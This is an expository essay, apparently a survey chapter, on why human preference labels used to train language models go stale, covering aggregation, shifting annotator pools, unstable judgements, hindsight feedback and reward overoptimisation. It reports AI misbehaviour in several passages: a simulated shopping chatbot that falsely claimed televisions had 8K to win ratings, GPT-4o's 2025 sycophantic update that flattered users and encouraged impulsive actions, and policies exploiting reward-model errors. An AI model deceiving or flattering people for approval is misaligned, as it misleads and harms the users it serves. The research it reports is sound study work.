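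Preference labels are human judgements, so the closest spatial work may be on expert judgements about places. Figueira, Conesa and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge and Recursive Bayesian Inference*, distinguish experts' views on a parameter of the statistical model from their estimates of something observable, such as the probability that a species lives in a given area. A change of support occurs when such an estimate and the field observations refer to different scales, for instance a whole district and a single pond. Their joint model links both to the same underlying process and adds terms that calibrate the experts against the observations.

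A dataset may not show whether annotators were asked "which answer do you prefer?" or "which answer would our customers prefer?" To answer the second question, annotators have to estimate what a much larger group prefers, and they may be wrong. Both questions produce the same kind of record, but only answers to the second are estimates that a developer could check against customers' own choices.

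### How a reward model counts votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average probability of beating the others. This average is known as the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly drawn pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

The reason is fairly simple. Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. It settles when, for every answer a,

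average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side rises with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Suppose that 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. If the developer collects equal numbers of judgements on every pair, the results are:

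| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to B, but B gets the higher score because it always beats C. Solving the equations puts B's score 0.53 above A's, so the reward model predicts that 63% of annotators would choose B over A, when only 45% do. The model ranks the answers B, A, C, but no annotator ranks them that way.

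If the developer had compared only A and B, A would have led by log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. Everyone ranks C below B, yet including C changes whether A or B wins. If the other two pairs split the remaining judgements equally, A would come out ahead only if comparisons between A and B made up more than about 69% of all judgements.

B could be the right choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 45% of annotators rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those that win head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the rule can pass over an option that beats every other one, as A does here. The same paper suggests that the rule may help explain why some models feel like "the safe average", though that is a prediction from the theory.

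The outcome depends on which answers happened to be in the comparison, which seems harder to defend. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the Borda count as an average over the distribution of answers that the developer sampled. If a later model never writes C, A would therefore beat B in the new dataset, even if the same people judged the answers and held the same views.

Pairwise choices also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that asks its customers whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of customers are well off and would each lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing it, while the other 20% would each gain 10. The average customer would gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% would choose not to see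 it. The paper shows that an ordinary regression on numerical ratings of benefit would recover the average. A model fitted to the choices can't do this here, because the choices would be the same if the poorer customers each gained only 1 unit.

### A new workforce can look like a change of mind

Suppose two groups of annotators judge the same pair of answers. In the first group, 80% prefer answer A, and in the second, 40% do. Neither rate changes over time. The first group supplies 75% of the labels in 2024 but only 25% by 2026, after the developer has switched vendors.

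2024: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

2026: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

The pooled share has fallen by 20 points, though nobody has changed their mind. In the reward model, answer A's lead has fallen from 0.85 to zero. A developer who sees only the totals might reasonably call this preference drift and discard the 2024 labels as out of date.

A changing mix of groups can also hide a real shift in preferences, or even make it look reversed. If preference for answer A had risen by 5 points in both groups, to 85% and 45%, the pooled share in 2026 would still have fallen by 15 points, to 55%.

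If the dataset records each annotator's group, the developer can separate the two causes. For two dates, the change in the pooled share is exactly

Σ (change in the group's share of labels) × (its average rate) + Σ (its average share of labels) × (change in its rate)

The averages are over the two dates. In the first example, the first sum is −0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = −20 points and the second is zero. Another way is to compare both years using the same mix, which with equal weights gives a pooled share of 60% in both.

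The result depends on how the developer groups the annotators, which is the modifiable areal unit problem again. The same data could show no change within any country but a large change within an age group. If a shift disappears after adjusting for country, the country mix can account for it, but some people may still have changed their minds.

Without group labels on individual choices, a developer may still know roughly how many annotators of each kind worked on each batch. Kuriwaki and McCartan analyse this problem for elections, where officials publish the vote totals and the racial make-up of each district. With two batches of labels, it amounts to solving two equations:

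0.75a + 0.25b = 70%

0.25a + 0.75b = 50%

The solution is a = 80% and b = 40%, which is correct here. But the calculation assumes that each group's rate was the same in both batches, so we can't use it to test whether preferences drifted. The same totals would arise if the groups had always agreed with each other and both had dropped from 70% to 50%.

Having many batches makes the estimate more stable, but it still needs an assumption of this kind. The simplest version is that a group's expected rate doesn't depend on the size of the group in a batch or the size of the batch itself. This assumption didn't hold for white voters in North Carolina. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on real election data with known answers. All of them tended to overestimate how differently racial groups voted and to underestimate how many people split their vote between parties.

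If the mix of users has changed in the same way as the mix of annotators, the average preference among users really has fallen to 50%, even though no individual's has. The mistake is to assume that the vendor's mix of annotators matches the mix of users. If three quarters of users had been in the first group throughout, the 2024 labels would still be the better guide to their preferences.

### Age, date and generation

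Even a developer who knows everyone's age may not be able to say why preferences changed. Social scientists distinguish three kinds of effect. An age effect comes from growing older, a period effect comes from events that touch everyone at the time, and a cohort effect comes from having been born in particular years. Here are some invented figures for the share of people who like an apologetic message to a manager:

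| Age | In 2016 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 40% |
| 40 | 60% | 50% |

One explanation is that people born a decade later are 10 points less fond of apologies, and that people keep their tastes for life. Another is that people become 10 points fonder of apologies with each decade of age, while a general change in manners lowers everyone's fondness by 10 points per decade. Both explanations fit all four figures exactly.

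More data of the same kind won't help, because the date is always equal to a person's birth year plus their age. In a model with straight-line effects,

preference = a · age + p · date + c · birth year

you can add any number to a and c, subtract it from p, and get exactly the same predictions. Following the same people wouldn't help either. Those born in 1986 are at 50% in both years, which could mean that nothing affected them or that two effects cancelled out.

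The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the general change in manners stopped in 2026, people born in 1986 would be at 60% by 2036 under the second explanation but would stay at 50% under the first.

Researchers have to choose between such explanations using an assumption from outside the data, such as that ageing doesn't affect the preference in question. That assumption is quite plausible for a dataset that spans only two or three years, since nobody ages much in that time. Sudden changes are also easier to explain than steady trends. If the preferences of people of all ages shift in the same month, a period effect is the natural explanation.

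Annotators also have a second kind of age, their time on the job. The date of a label equals the annotator's hiring date plus their experience, so the same problem arises on a scale of months. Suppose labels gradually move toward shorter answers. Annotators may have learned to spot padding, tastes may have changed, or the vendor may have begun hiring different people. If the developer assumes the vendor recruited the same sort of people throughout, comparing new hires from different months isolates the effect of the date. Without an assumption like that, the three trends can't be told apart.

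### What preference datasets lack

Pan and Banerjee knew the coordinates and the month of all 15,725 ozone readings. A preference label without an annotator, a date or a place has no coordinates, and no latent process can put it back where it came from. (Which fields a dataset should record is a separate question.)

*Whose Gold?* shows how often even the first of these is a problem. It could not compare annotator pools on two well-known datasets. HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores for each answer without annotator identities, and PRISM assigns each conversation to one participant, so no two people judge the same item. Few datasets have several judgements per item and keep them separate.

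Spatial models also rely on a measure of distance. Ozone levels a kilometre apart are usually similar, which is why readings from a few hundred stations can help estimate levels across a whole state. It's much less clear which annotators should count as close. A nurse in Manila might have more in common with a nurse in Ohio than with a software engineer across the street on medical questions, but less on questions about manners.

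One option is to learn the distances from the choices themselves. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward modelling, which learns a small set of basic reward functions and represents each annotator as a weighted combination of them. Two annotators with similar weights are then close together, whatever their nationality or age. The basic functions come from a large initial dataset, and developers can add new annotators later by estimating only their weights. This seems well suited to a changing workforce, but no choice of weights can represent a new preference that isn't a combination of the old basic functions.

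The ozone stations also recorded through the same eight years, though with gaps, so the analysts could compare one place with itself over time. A developer who hires one group in 2024 and another in 2026, and gives them different prompts, has no such overlap. Any difference between the two batches could come from the people, the prompts or the date. The developer could begin to separate these effects only if some of the same annotators or items appeared in both batches.

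When the context is missing, a developer can still look for signs that it mattered. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tried this on a real dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but they didn't tell the model which criterion applied to each pair. The method detected that something unrecorded was affecting the choices, but it doesn't identify what, because two groups of annotators, two dates or two rulebooks could each produce the same wide range of scores.

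## How human judgements change after they are recorded

The most direct way to check whether a recorded judgement still holds is to ask the same person about the same item again. Researchers have done this after a few days, after people had acted on a chatbot's answer and, for social and political attitudes, after several years. A person's answer can change even when their preference hasn't, because they may have been unsure all along or may since have learned how the advice turned out.

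### The same dilemma a few days later

*Moral Change or Noise?* asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants could take part in five sessions, on average 45 hours apart, with 60 choices in each. Of the 1,410 people who started, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

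Six of the dilemmas came back in every session, twice each time. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the two patients so that people would be less likely to recognise them. For each person and dilemma, they calculated

stability = (times the person gave their more common answer) / (times the person saw the dilemma)

On average, people went against their own more common answer between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent on the easiest dilemmas, in which seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

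These percentages understate how often two labels from the same person would conflict. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 0.8, but two of those ten answers drawn at random would disagree 36% of the time. Even a person who tossed a coin at each of ten showings would have an average stability of about 0.62, not 0.5, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

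All of this could happen without anyone changing their mind. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person whose scores for two patients differ by 1.39 will pick the lower-scoring one 20% of the time, even if their preferences never change. With a difference of 2.75, they will do so 6% of the time. The researchers argue that the instability isn't just random noise, partly because people changed their answers more on dilemmas that were difficult for them. But they define difficulty by how close the two patients' scores are for that person, and a fixed preference with random error also produces more changes when the scores are close.

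The repeats within a session could help to settle this. Sessions lasted about 22 minutes, so two answers from the same session should differ mainly because of noise, whereas answers from different sessions can differ because of noise and change together. Suppose a person picks patient A with probability p in one session and q in another, and that each answer is otherwise independent. Then

disagreement between the sessions − average disagreement within them = (p − q)²

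For someone who goes from 90% to 60%, two answers disagree 33% of the time within a session, on average, and 42% of the time between sessions. The difference is 0.09, which is 0.3 squared. If the person's probabilities stay the same, the expected difference is zero, however careless the person is. (People who remember their first answer and repeat it would make the disagreement within a session too small, so the calculation isn't foolproof.)

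*Moral Change or Noise?* collected the answers needed for this comparison but pooled them into one stability score, so its 6% to 20% range mixes noise and change in unknown proportions. Developers need to know the proportions because collecting several judgements per item reduces noise, while giving older labels less weight can help only with change.

The other choices in each session provide better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They checked how often the models from two sessions picked the same patient across 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance agreement. Models from sessions further apart in time tended to agree less. This correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but at −0.12 it is too weak to predict much about how far the models from any two sessions will disagree.

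Constant noise wouldn't produce this pattern, because a model fitted to careless answers would be as unreliable after two days as after eight. However, people may have grown more careless in later sessions. They also had more practice by then, and the study can't separate the effects of practice and time.

The researchers split the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups:

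| | Models agree more across sessions | Models agree less across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| More stable answers to repeated dilemmas | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less stable answers to repeated dilemmas | 55 people | 153 people |

People in the top row came to rely more heavily on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired, or practice may have helped them work out what they thought. The researchers say that choices alone can't show which explanation is right. A developer would probably want to follow the later answers only if the change came from practice.

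The 153 people in the bottom right kept weighing many facts, and the weights changed from session to session. For this group, the paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and its measure of how much the weights had changed. But that measure is a running total of squared changes, so it can only rise, even for someone who answers at random.

Neural networks each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for these 153 people than for the 147 most stable ones. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on everyone's choices together, though it made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Inconsistent people are hard to predict, so both differences would appear even if nobody's preferences had changed.

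A more informative test measured how the errors of a network trained on one session changed over later sessions. For the least stable group, errors rose with distance from the training session in three cases out of four. The paper's coefficients imply that a network trained on this group's first session became about four percentage points less accurate by the end of the fifth, a little over a week later, compared with two points for the most stable group. The participants were laypeople making decisions about invented patients, though, so these rates may not apply to choices between chatbot answers.

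### After people act on an answer

Annotators usually judge an answer before anybody has used it. The annotator who picked the apologetic message in February 2024 never learned whether the manager agreed to the request.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to collect people's opinions during a chatbot conversation and again later. When a participant discusses one of nine topics with a chatbot, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE displays a form to collect ratings on a five-point scale. It then checks the participant's Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares much of its wording with the conversation. Such a message suggests that the person may have acted on the answer, for example by booking a hotel. If BITE finds one, it displays the conversation again and asks for new ratings.

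Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second set of ratings, on average 44 hours after the first.

| Rating | Changed | Rose | Fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

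On every measure, participants rated answers lower more often than higher the second time. The p-values are surprisingly high for such lopsided counts. All 29 clarity ratings fell, so treating them as separate observations would give a p-value far below 0.001. The reported 0.068 is what the test gives for four people whose ratings all moved in the same direction, so the team probably compared each participant's averages. That would be the right choice, because ratings from one person are not independent, but it means the result for trust rests on at most eight people. With five measures, there is also about a one in five chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 by luck.

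Some of the decline may come from the rating scale. If the first ratings were mostly near the top, random changes would tend to lower them. A comparison group that rated the same answers twice without doing anything in between would have shown how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

The interviews are more informative about why people revised their ratings. One participant had relied on ChatGPT to confidently email colleagues about a workplace policy, and a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings of an answer about a school project after reading several papers on the subject. A third followed a recipe, needed YouTube to understand it and ended up with less food than expected, but BITE had not collected ratings for that conversation.

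These people probably wanted the same things throughout, such as a correct policy or a filling meal, and later had better information about whether they had them. A label recorded too early is therefore a different problem from preference drift. It may already be wrong when the annotator records it, and a new dataset of equally early labels would repeat the mistake. Later judgements have faults too. Gebreegziabher and colleagues mention hindsight bias, in which people blame advice that was sensible at the time for a bad outcome.

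Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied what happens when a developer trains a model on early judgements. In one of their simulated settings, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products. The chatbot can see every feature of each product, but the customer has to rely on what it says. The customer's true benefit is

- 0 if they buy nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the feature they need
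- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid

A customer who pays $1,200 for a suitable television when another costs $900 therefore scores 0.75.

An evaluator who rates a shopping chatbot as soon as the conversation ends has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and that prediction depends on what the chatbot has just said. The chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by making a bad purchase sound good. When Liang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on such ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the model falsely claimed that two of the three televisions had it.

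In the alternative method, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. Satisfaction and true benefit both rose with this method, and the chatbot told customers that none of the televisions had 8K. A customer can then leave without buying, for a true benefit of 0 instead of −1. In theory, the method still works with imperfect simulated outcomes, as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

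A larger language model played both the customers and the evaluators, so the training results come from simulation. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with real people, who made better choices and were more satisfied when they used the models trained on hindsight feedback. Shopping suits the method because it's easy to tell whether a television has the right feature. It would be harder to simulate how an apologetic message affects someone's relationship with their manager over a year.

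Developers can't rely on users to report such outcomes unprompted. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to examine 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It found evidence in 0.018% of them, or about 270, that users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, such as saying that they regretted listening to it. The true number is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

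### User ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of honest help. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version on 28 April.

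OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. This explanation is narrower than the claim that thumbs-up ratings make a model worse. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It lists several changes in the update, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a different use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company says this was "likely amplifying the shift". It also says memory can make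 sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for the separate contributions, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown. Changes that look harmless individually can combine to favour flattery. Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and three training changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.4 points. With any two of these changes, the honest answer still leads by 0.2 points, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

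The tests before release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on signals such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could easily have had the same weakness as the ratings used in training.

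OpenAI's account gives no indication that the ratings were out of date. They came from people using ChatGPT, and the update also included fresher data. Recent labels can still mislead a developer if people rate an answer before they know how useful it is. OpenAI also says that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. An agreeable answer may do more harm in those conversations than in one about a recipe.

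*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of use in five experiments with 3,075 participants. When people could choose between response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic AI because it made them feel most understood, not for the quality of its advice. By the end of a three-week study, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

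A preference label from the first day would probably have favoured the sycophantic model. Labels from the end of the third week might have favoured it too, because by then people were relying on it more. Waiting may not correct a preference if using the model has helped to shape that preference. (Whether a developer should follow a preference formed in this way is a separate question.)

### Attitudes over several years

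The best evidence about longer periods comes from panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey. The survey interviewed groups of Americans three times each, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

Three interviews make it possible to distinguish lasting change from noise. Consider people who answered "yes" in the first interview and "no" in the second. If their underlying view is settled and they answer with some random error, the two interviews are equally good evidence of it, and the third answer could go either way. If they really changed their minds, the third answer is more likely to be "no". In simplified form, the model is

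expected third answer = constant + b · (φ · second answer + (1 − φ) · first answer)

where b measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. Settled views with random error give a φ of 0.5, and lasting changes push φ toward 1.

Kiley and Vaisey found a complicated pattern that was, overall, more consistent with people holding settled views. Most changes between interviews were short-lived or came from measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and for public behaviour and high-profile issues. The age difference could matter for preference data, since the InstructGPT contractors who reported their demographics were mostly young.

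Public opinion can shift even if no one changes their mind, because new generations replace older ones. Suppose a fifth of adults are replaced over ten years, and 70% of the newcomers favour an answer, compared with 30% of the people they replace. Support then rises by 0.2 × 40 = 8 percentage points. A developer who kept the same annotators for those ten years would miss the whole shift.

On a few topics, opinion has moved faster than this. Gallup found that 27% of American adults supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71% in 2023. Replacement alone could hardly explain this rise. At the same rate of turnover, the newcomers would have had to be about 80 points more supportive than the people they replaced, so many individuals must have changed their minds.

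Even so, the average rise was only about 1.6 points a year. At that rate, support would have grown by less than 4 points over the 28 months the invented chatbot had been in service. A change of that size could reverse the majority answer only if opinion had been almost evenly divided. A court ruling or a pandemic could shift opinion much faster, but most moral and political attitudes probably change too slowly to make two-year-old labels seriously wrong.

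This evidence is less reassuring for preferences about chatbots. The survey asks about matters such as religion, politics and family life, on which adults have had decades to form a view. Few people had used a modern chatbot before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so their preferences about the length, tone and flattery of its responses may be much less settled. Panel data on political attitudes can't show how quickly those preferences change.

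### Do models lag behind opinion?

If people's preferences change and the training data does not, a model should match its users' preferences less well over time. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a model trained on language from one moment might enshrine temporary values and norms. It cites evidence that models do worse on text from outside their training period, and that newer data reduced this problem but making the model larger did not. However, that evidence is about predicting text, and a model can predict new phrases badly without having outdated values.

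In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) uses language models to estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable, which courts often have to decide. He describes a "democratic lag", in which models reflect past majorities instead of present ones, and asks whether a negligence case in 2025 should rely on a model trained before the #MeToo movement or the pandemic. His suggestions include labelling models with their knowledge cutoff and avoiding them where attitudes are changing quickly. However, he asserts the lag without testing for it, and a knowledge cutoff doesn't show when annotators made their judgements.

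Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, provide one of the few tests. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as politics, religion and ethics in rounds called waves. They took 75 questions that appeared in all of the last three waves and had models estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. The score for one question is

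1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

where the distance is how many steps along the scale you would have to move the model's answers, on average, to match the survey. If everyone surveyed chose "strongly agree" on a four-option question, and the model put everyone at "agree", the distance would be 1 and the score 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, both came closer to the latest survey wave, with interviews from 2017 to 2022, than to the waves of 2010–2014 and 2005–2009. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the annotators were contemporary and the internet now supplies more text than it used to, but they didn't test either explanation. Comparing the same models before and after preference training would show whether the annotators made a difference.

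The result counts against the strongest version of the lag claim, in which a model trained on decades of text expresses the average opinion of those decades. It is much weaker evidence against a lag of a few years. The halfway point between the middles of the last two waves is about the beginning of 2016, so if opinion moved steadily in one direction, a model that reflected the opinions of 2017 would still be closest to the latest wave. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it could be eight years behind and still pass this test. The test also cannot detect a lag behind opinions that formed after 2022, when the latest wave ended.

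The choice of countries also favours the latest wave. Liu and colleagues compared each country's answers in that wave with the model's answers and with the average human answers, and kept only the countries where the two scores differed by less than 0.02. Six countries remained for GPT-5, including Argentina, Japan and South Korea but not the United States, and seven for DeepSeek-R1. Because the models scored below the human average for most countries, this rule tends to select countries where they happened to do unusually well in the latest wave. Some of that good performance would be due to chance and would not carry over to earlier waves, so the models would score lower on those waves even if they matched all periods equally well.

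Averaging over 75 questions could hide a lag on the few topics where judgements changed quickly. If an outdated model scored 0.15 lower on five questions and the same on the other seventy, its average would fall by only 0.01.

The prompt instructed models to base their answers on their understanding of "how humans may respond", so it tested how well they could predict public opinion, perhaps using published results from the survey itself. A chatbot might accurately predict that most people now consider working from home normal and still write the apologetic message.

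Using 144 questions from the latest wave, the same study found large differences between countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 for the United States and Chile but only 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. GPT-5 had the highest average across all countries, at 0.86. Asking in the local language often helped. For China, it raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.82 to 0.85 and GPT-5's from 0.83 to 0.86, though for Germany it left GPT-5's score practically unchanged. For a user in Cairo, it may matter more that a model reflects opinion in other countries than whether that opinion dates from 2019 or 2025.

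## Labels on answers from older models

A preference label can lose its value even if people's preferences stay the same, because the model's answers have changed. The annotator of February 2024 compared two messages to a manager, one apologetic and one matter-of-fact. Suppose a newer policy never apologises, and writes one message that explains how colleagues can reach the sender on Fridays and another that doesn't. Most people would prefer the first message now, as they would have in 2024, but the old label is about apologies, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

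### How a policy outruns its reward model

Policy shift happens during training as well as between releases. At first, the policy writes answers much like those in the preference data, but training makes low-scoring answers rare. The remaining answers differ in ways that annotators seldom had to judge.

The reward model's scores for these answers move closer together. In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the policy write two answers to each of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and calculated the difference between the two scores. The variance of these differences shrank as training went on. They conclude that the reward model was losing its ability to tell answers apart. That is plausible, but the policy's answers may also have become more alike. Two equally good answers should get similar scores. The measurement can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include anyone's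 judgement of the pairs.

Training doesn't stop when the scores become less informative. As real differences in quality shrink, the reward model's errors account for more of the remaining differences in score, and the policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates. This is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in a simulation where a fixed "gold" reward model played the part of the human annotators. They fitted other reward models to its choices and trained policies against those. The fitted models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score follows

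gain = d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of preference data. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20. The gain falls to zero at a KL divergence of about 148, and beyond that the policy is worse than the model it started from.

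Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimizing a separate reward model also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

More labels help, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

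√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 40%. In experiments with datasets of those sizes and a large gold reward model, the highest gain followed this pattern closely, although log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

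Every labelled answer in those experiments came from the model that Aouad and colleagues then optimised, so the labels were as fresh as possible. A developer who reuses answers from another model probably has less room to optimise.

### Collecting again, or stretching the old labels

The obvious remedy is to have annotators judge the new answers, update the reward model and continue training. Lambert's two early examples of training in several rounds are the first versions of Claude, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, and Meta's Llama 2, which had 14 stages of data collection. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Meta started its reward models on public preference datasets while it was still collecting its own labels. Lambert adds that developers widely assume they need judgements on the current model's answers, but that this need is "not well documented".

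New labels are expensive, so Dou and colleagues looked for a way to adapt the reward model without any. They published the method, MetaRM, at a conference as *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (2025). Each training step has four parts:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, which nobody labels.
2. The developer calculates how far apart the reward model's scores for these answers are, and temporarily changes the reward model to spread them further.
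3. With this temporary version, the developer calculates the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the old labelled pairs.
4. The developer goes back to the original version and adjusts it in the direction that would have lowered that loss.

For k answers s₁ to sₖ to a prompt x, the measure of spread is

J = (2/k²) · Σ σ( |r(x, sᵢ) − r(x, sⱼ)| ), summed over all pairs i < j

If θ stands for the reward model's parameters and L for the loss on the old pairs, the update is

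θ′ = θ + η ∇J(θ)

new θ = θ − α ∇L(θ′)

where η and α are step sizes. Dou and colleagues explain that the reward model learns more from old pairs that also help to separate the new answers. In the office example, an old pair in which only one message gave practical details might count for more, and a pair that differed only in its apology might count for less.

J depends on the absolute difference between two scores, so it would be just as high if the reward model gave the higher score to the message without contact details. Only the old labels can show which answer should score higher. If no old pair bears on the difference between the new answers, the method could widen the gap between their scores in an arbitrary direction.

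Dou and colleagues tested it on a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, using public preference data for dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts. After each round of training, people compared the new policy's answers to 100 prompts with those of the starting model. The new policy won this often, with the rest being ties or losses:

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
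|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
| Helpful dialogue | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
| Summaries | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

The old labels therefore supported three or four rounds of improvement. With 100 prompts, any one of the final declines could be due to chance, but all three tasks had one, and GPT-4's judgements showed the same pattern. The reward was still rising in the fourth round of dialogue training, which is consistent with overoptimisation.

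The best round also beat ordinary RLHF, winning 58% of comparisons on harmlessness, 67% on helpfulness and 54% on summaries. This probably overstates the method's advantage, because ordinary RLHF apparently got only one round. A fairer test would have run ordinary RLHF for the same number of rounds.

### A better reward model for the wrong policy

If reward models work best on answers like those they learned from, a high score on a general test shouldn't guarantee that a reward model will train another model well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardBench 2* with 17 reward models. They used each one to train the same policy, an early version of the open model Tulu 3, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. They also used each reward model for a simpler task, picking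 the best of 16 answers without changing the policy.

| Reward model | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's score after PPO | Score when picking the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, similar prompts (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Built on Tulu, other prompts (2 models) | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct (3 models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

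The other three were deliberately bad reward models. The Llama-based models had the highest test scores and were the best at picking answers, but they improved the policy least. This is probably because picking the best of 16 answers changes the output only slightly, by a KL divergence of at most about 1.8, while PPO can change the policy enough that it produces answers the reward model scores wrongly.

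This is indirect evidence about age, because the Llama and Tulu models were from the same period and shared a base model. But if a difference in later training matters this much, a reward model from two generations ago is a risky choice, however accurate it is. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own model instead of reusing the finished reward model.

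### Fresh answers against stored ones

With DPO, a developer can easily compare sources of answers by changing the dataset and keeping everything else the same. Answers are "on-policy", or *fresh*, if they come from the model in training or a recent version of it, and "off-policy", or *stored*, if they come from elsewhere.

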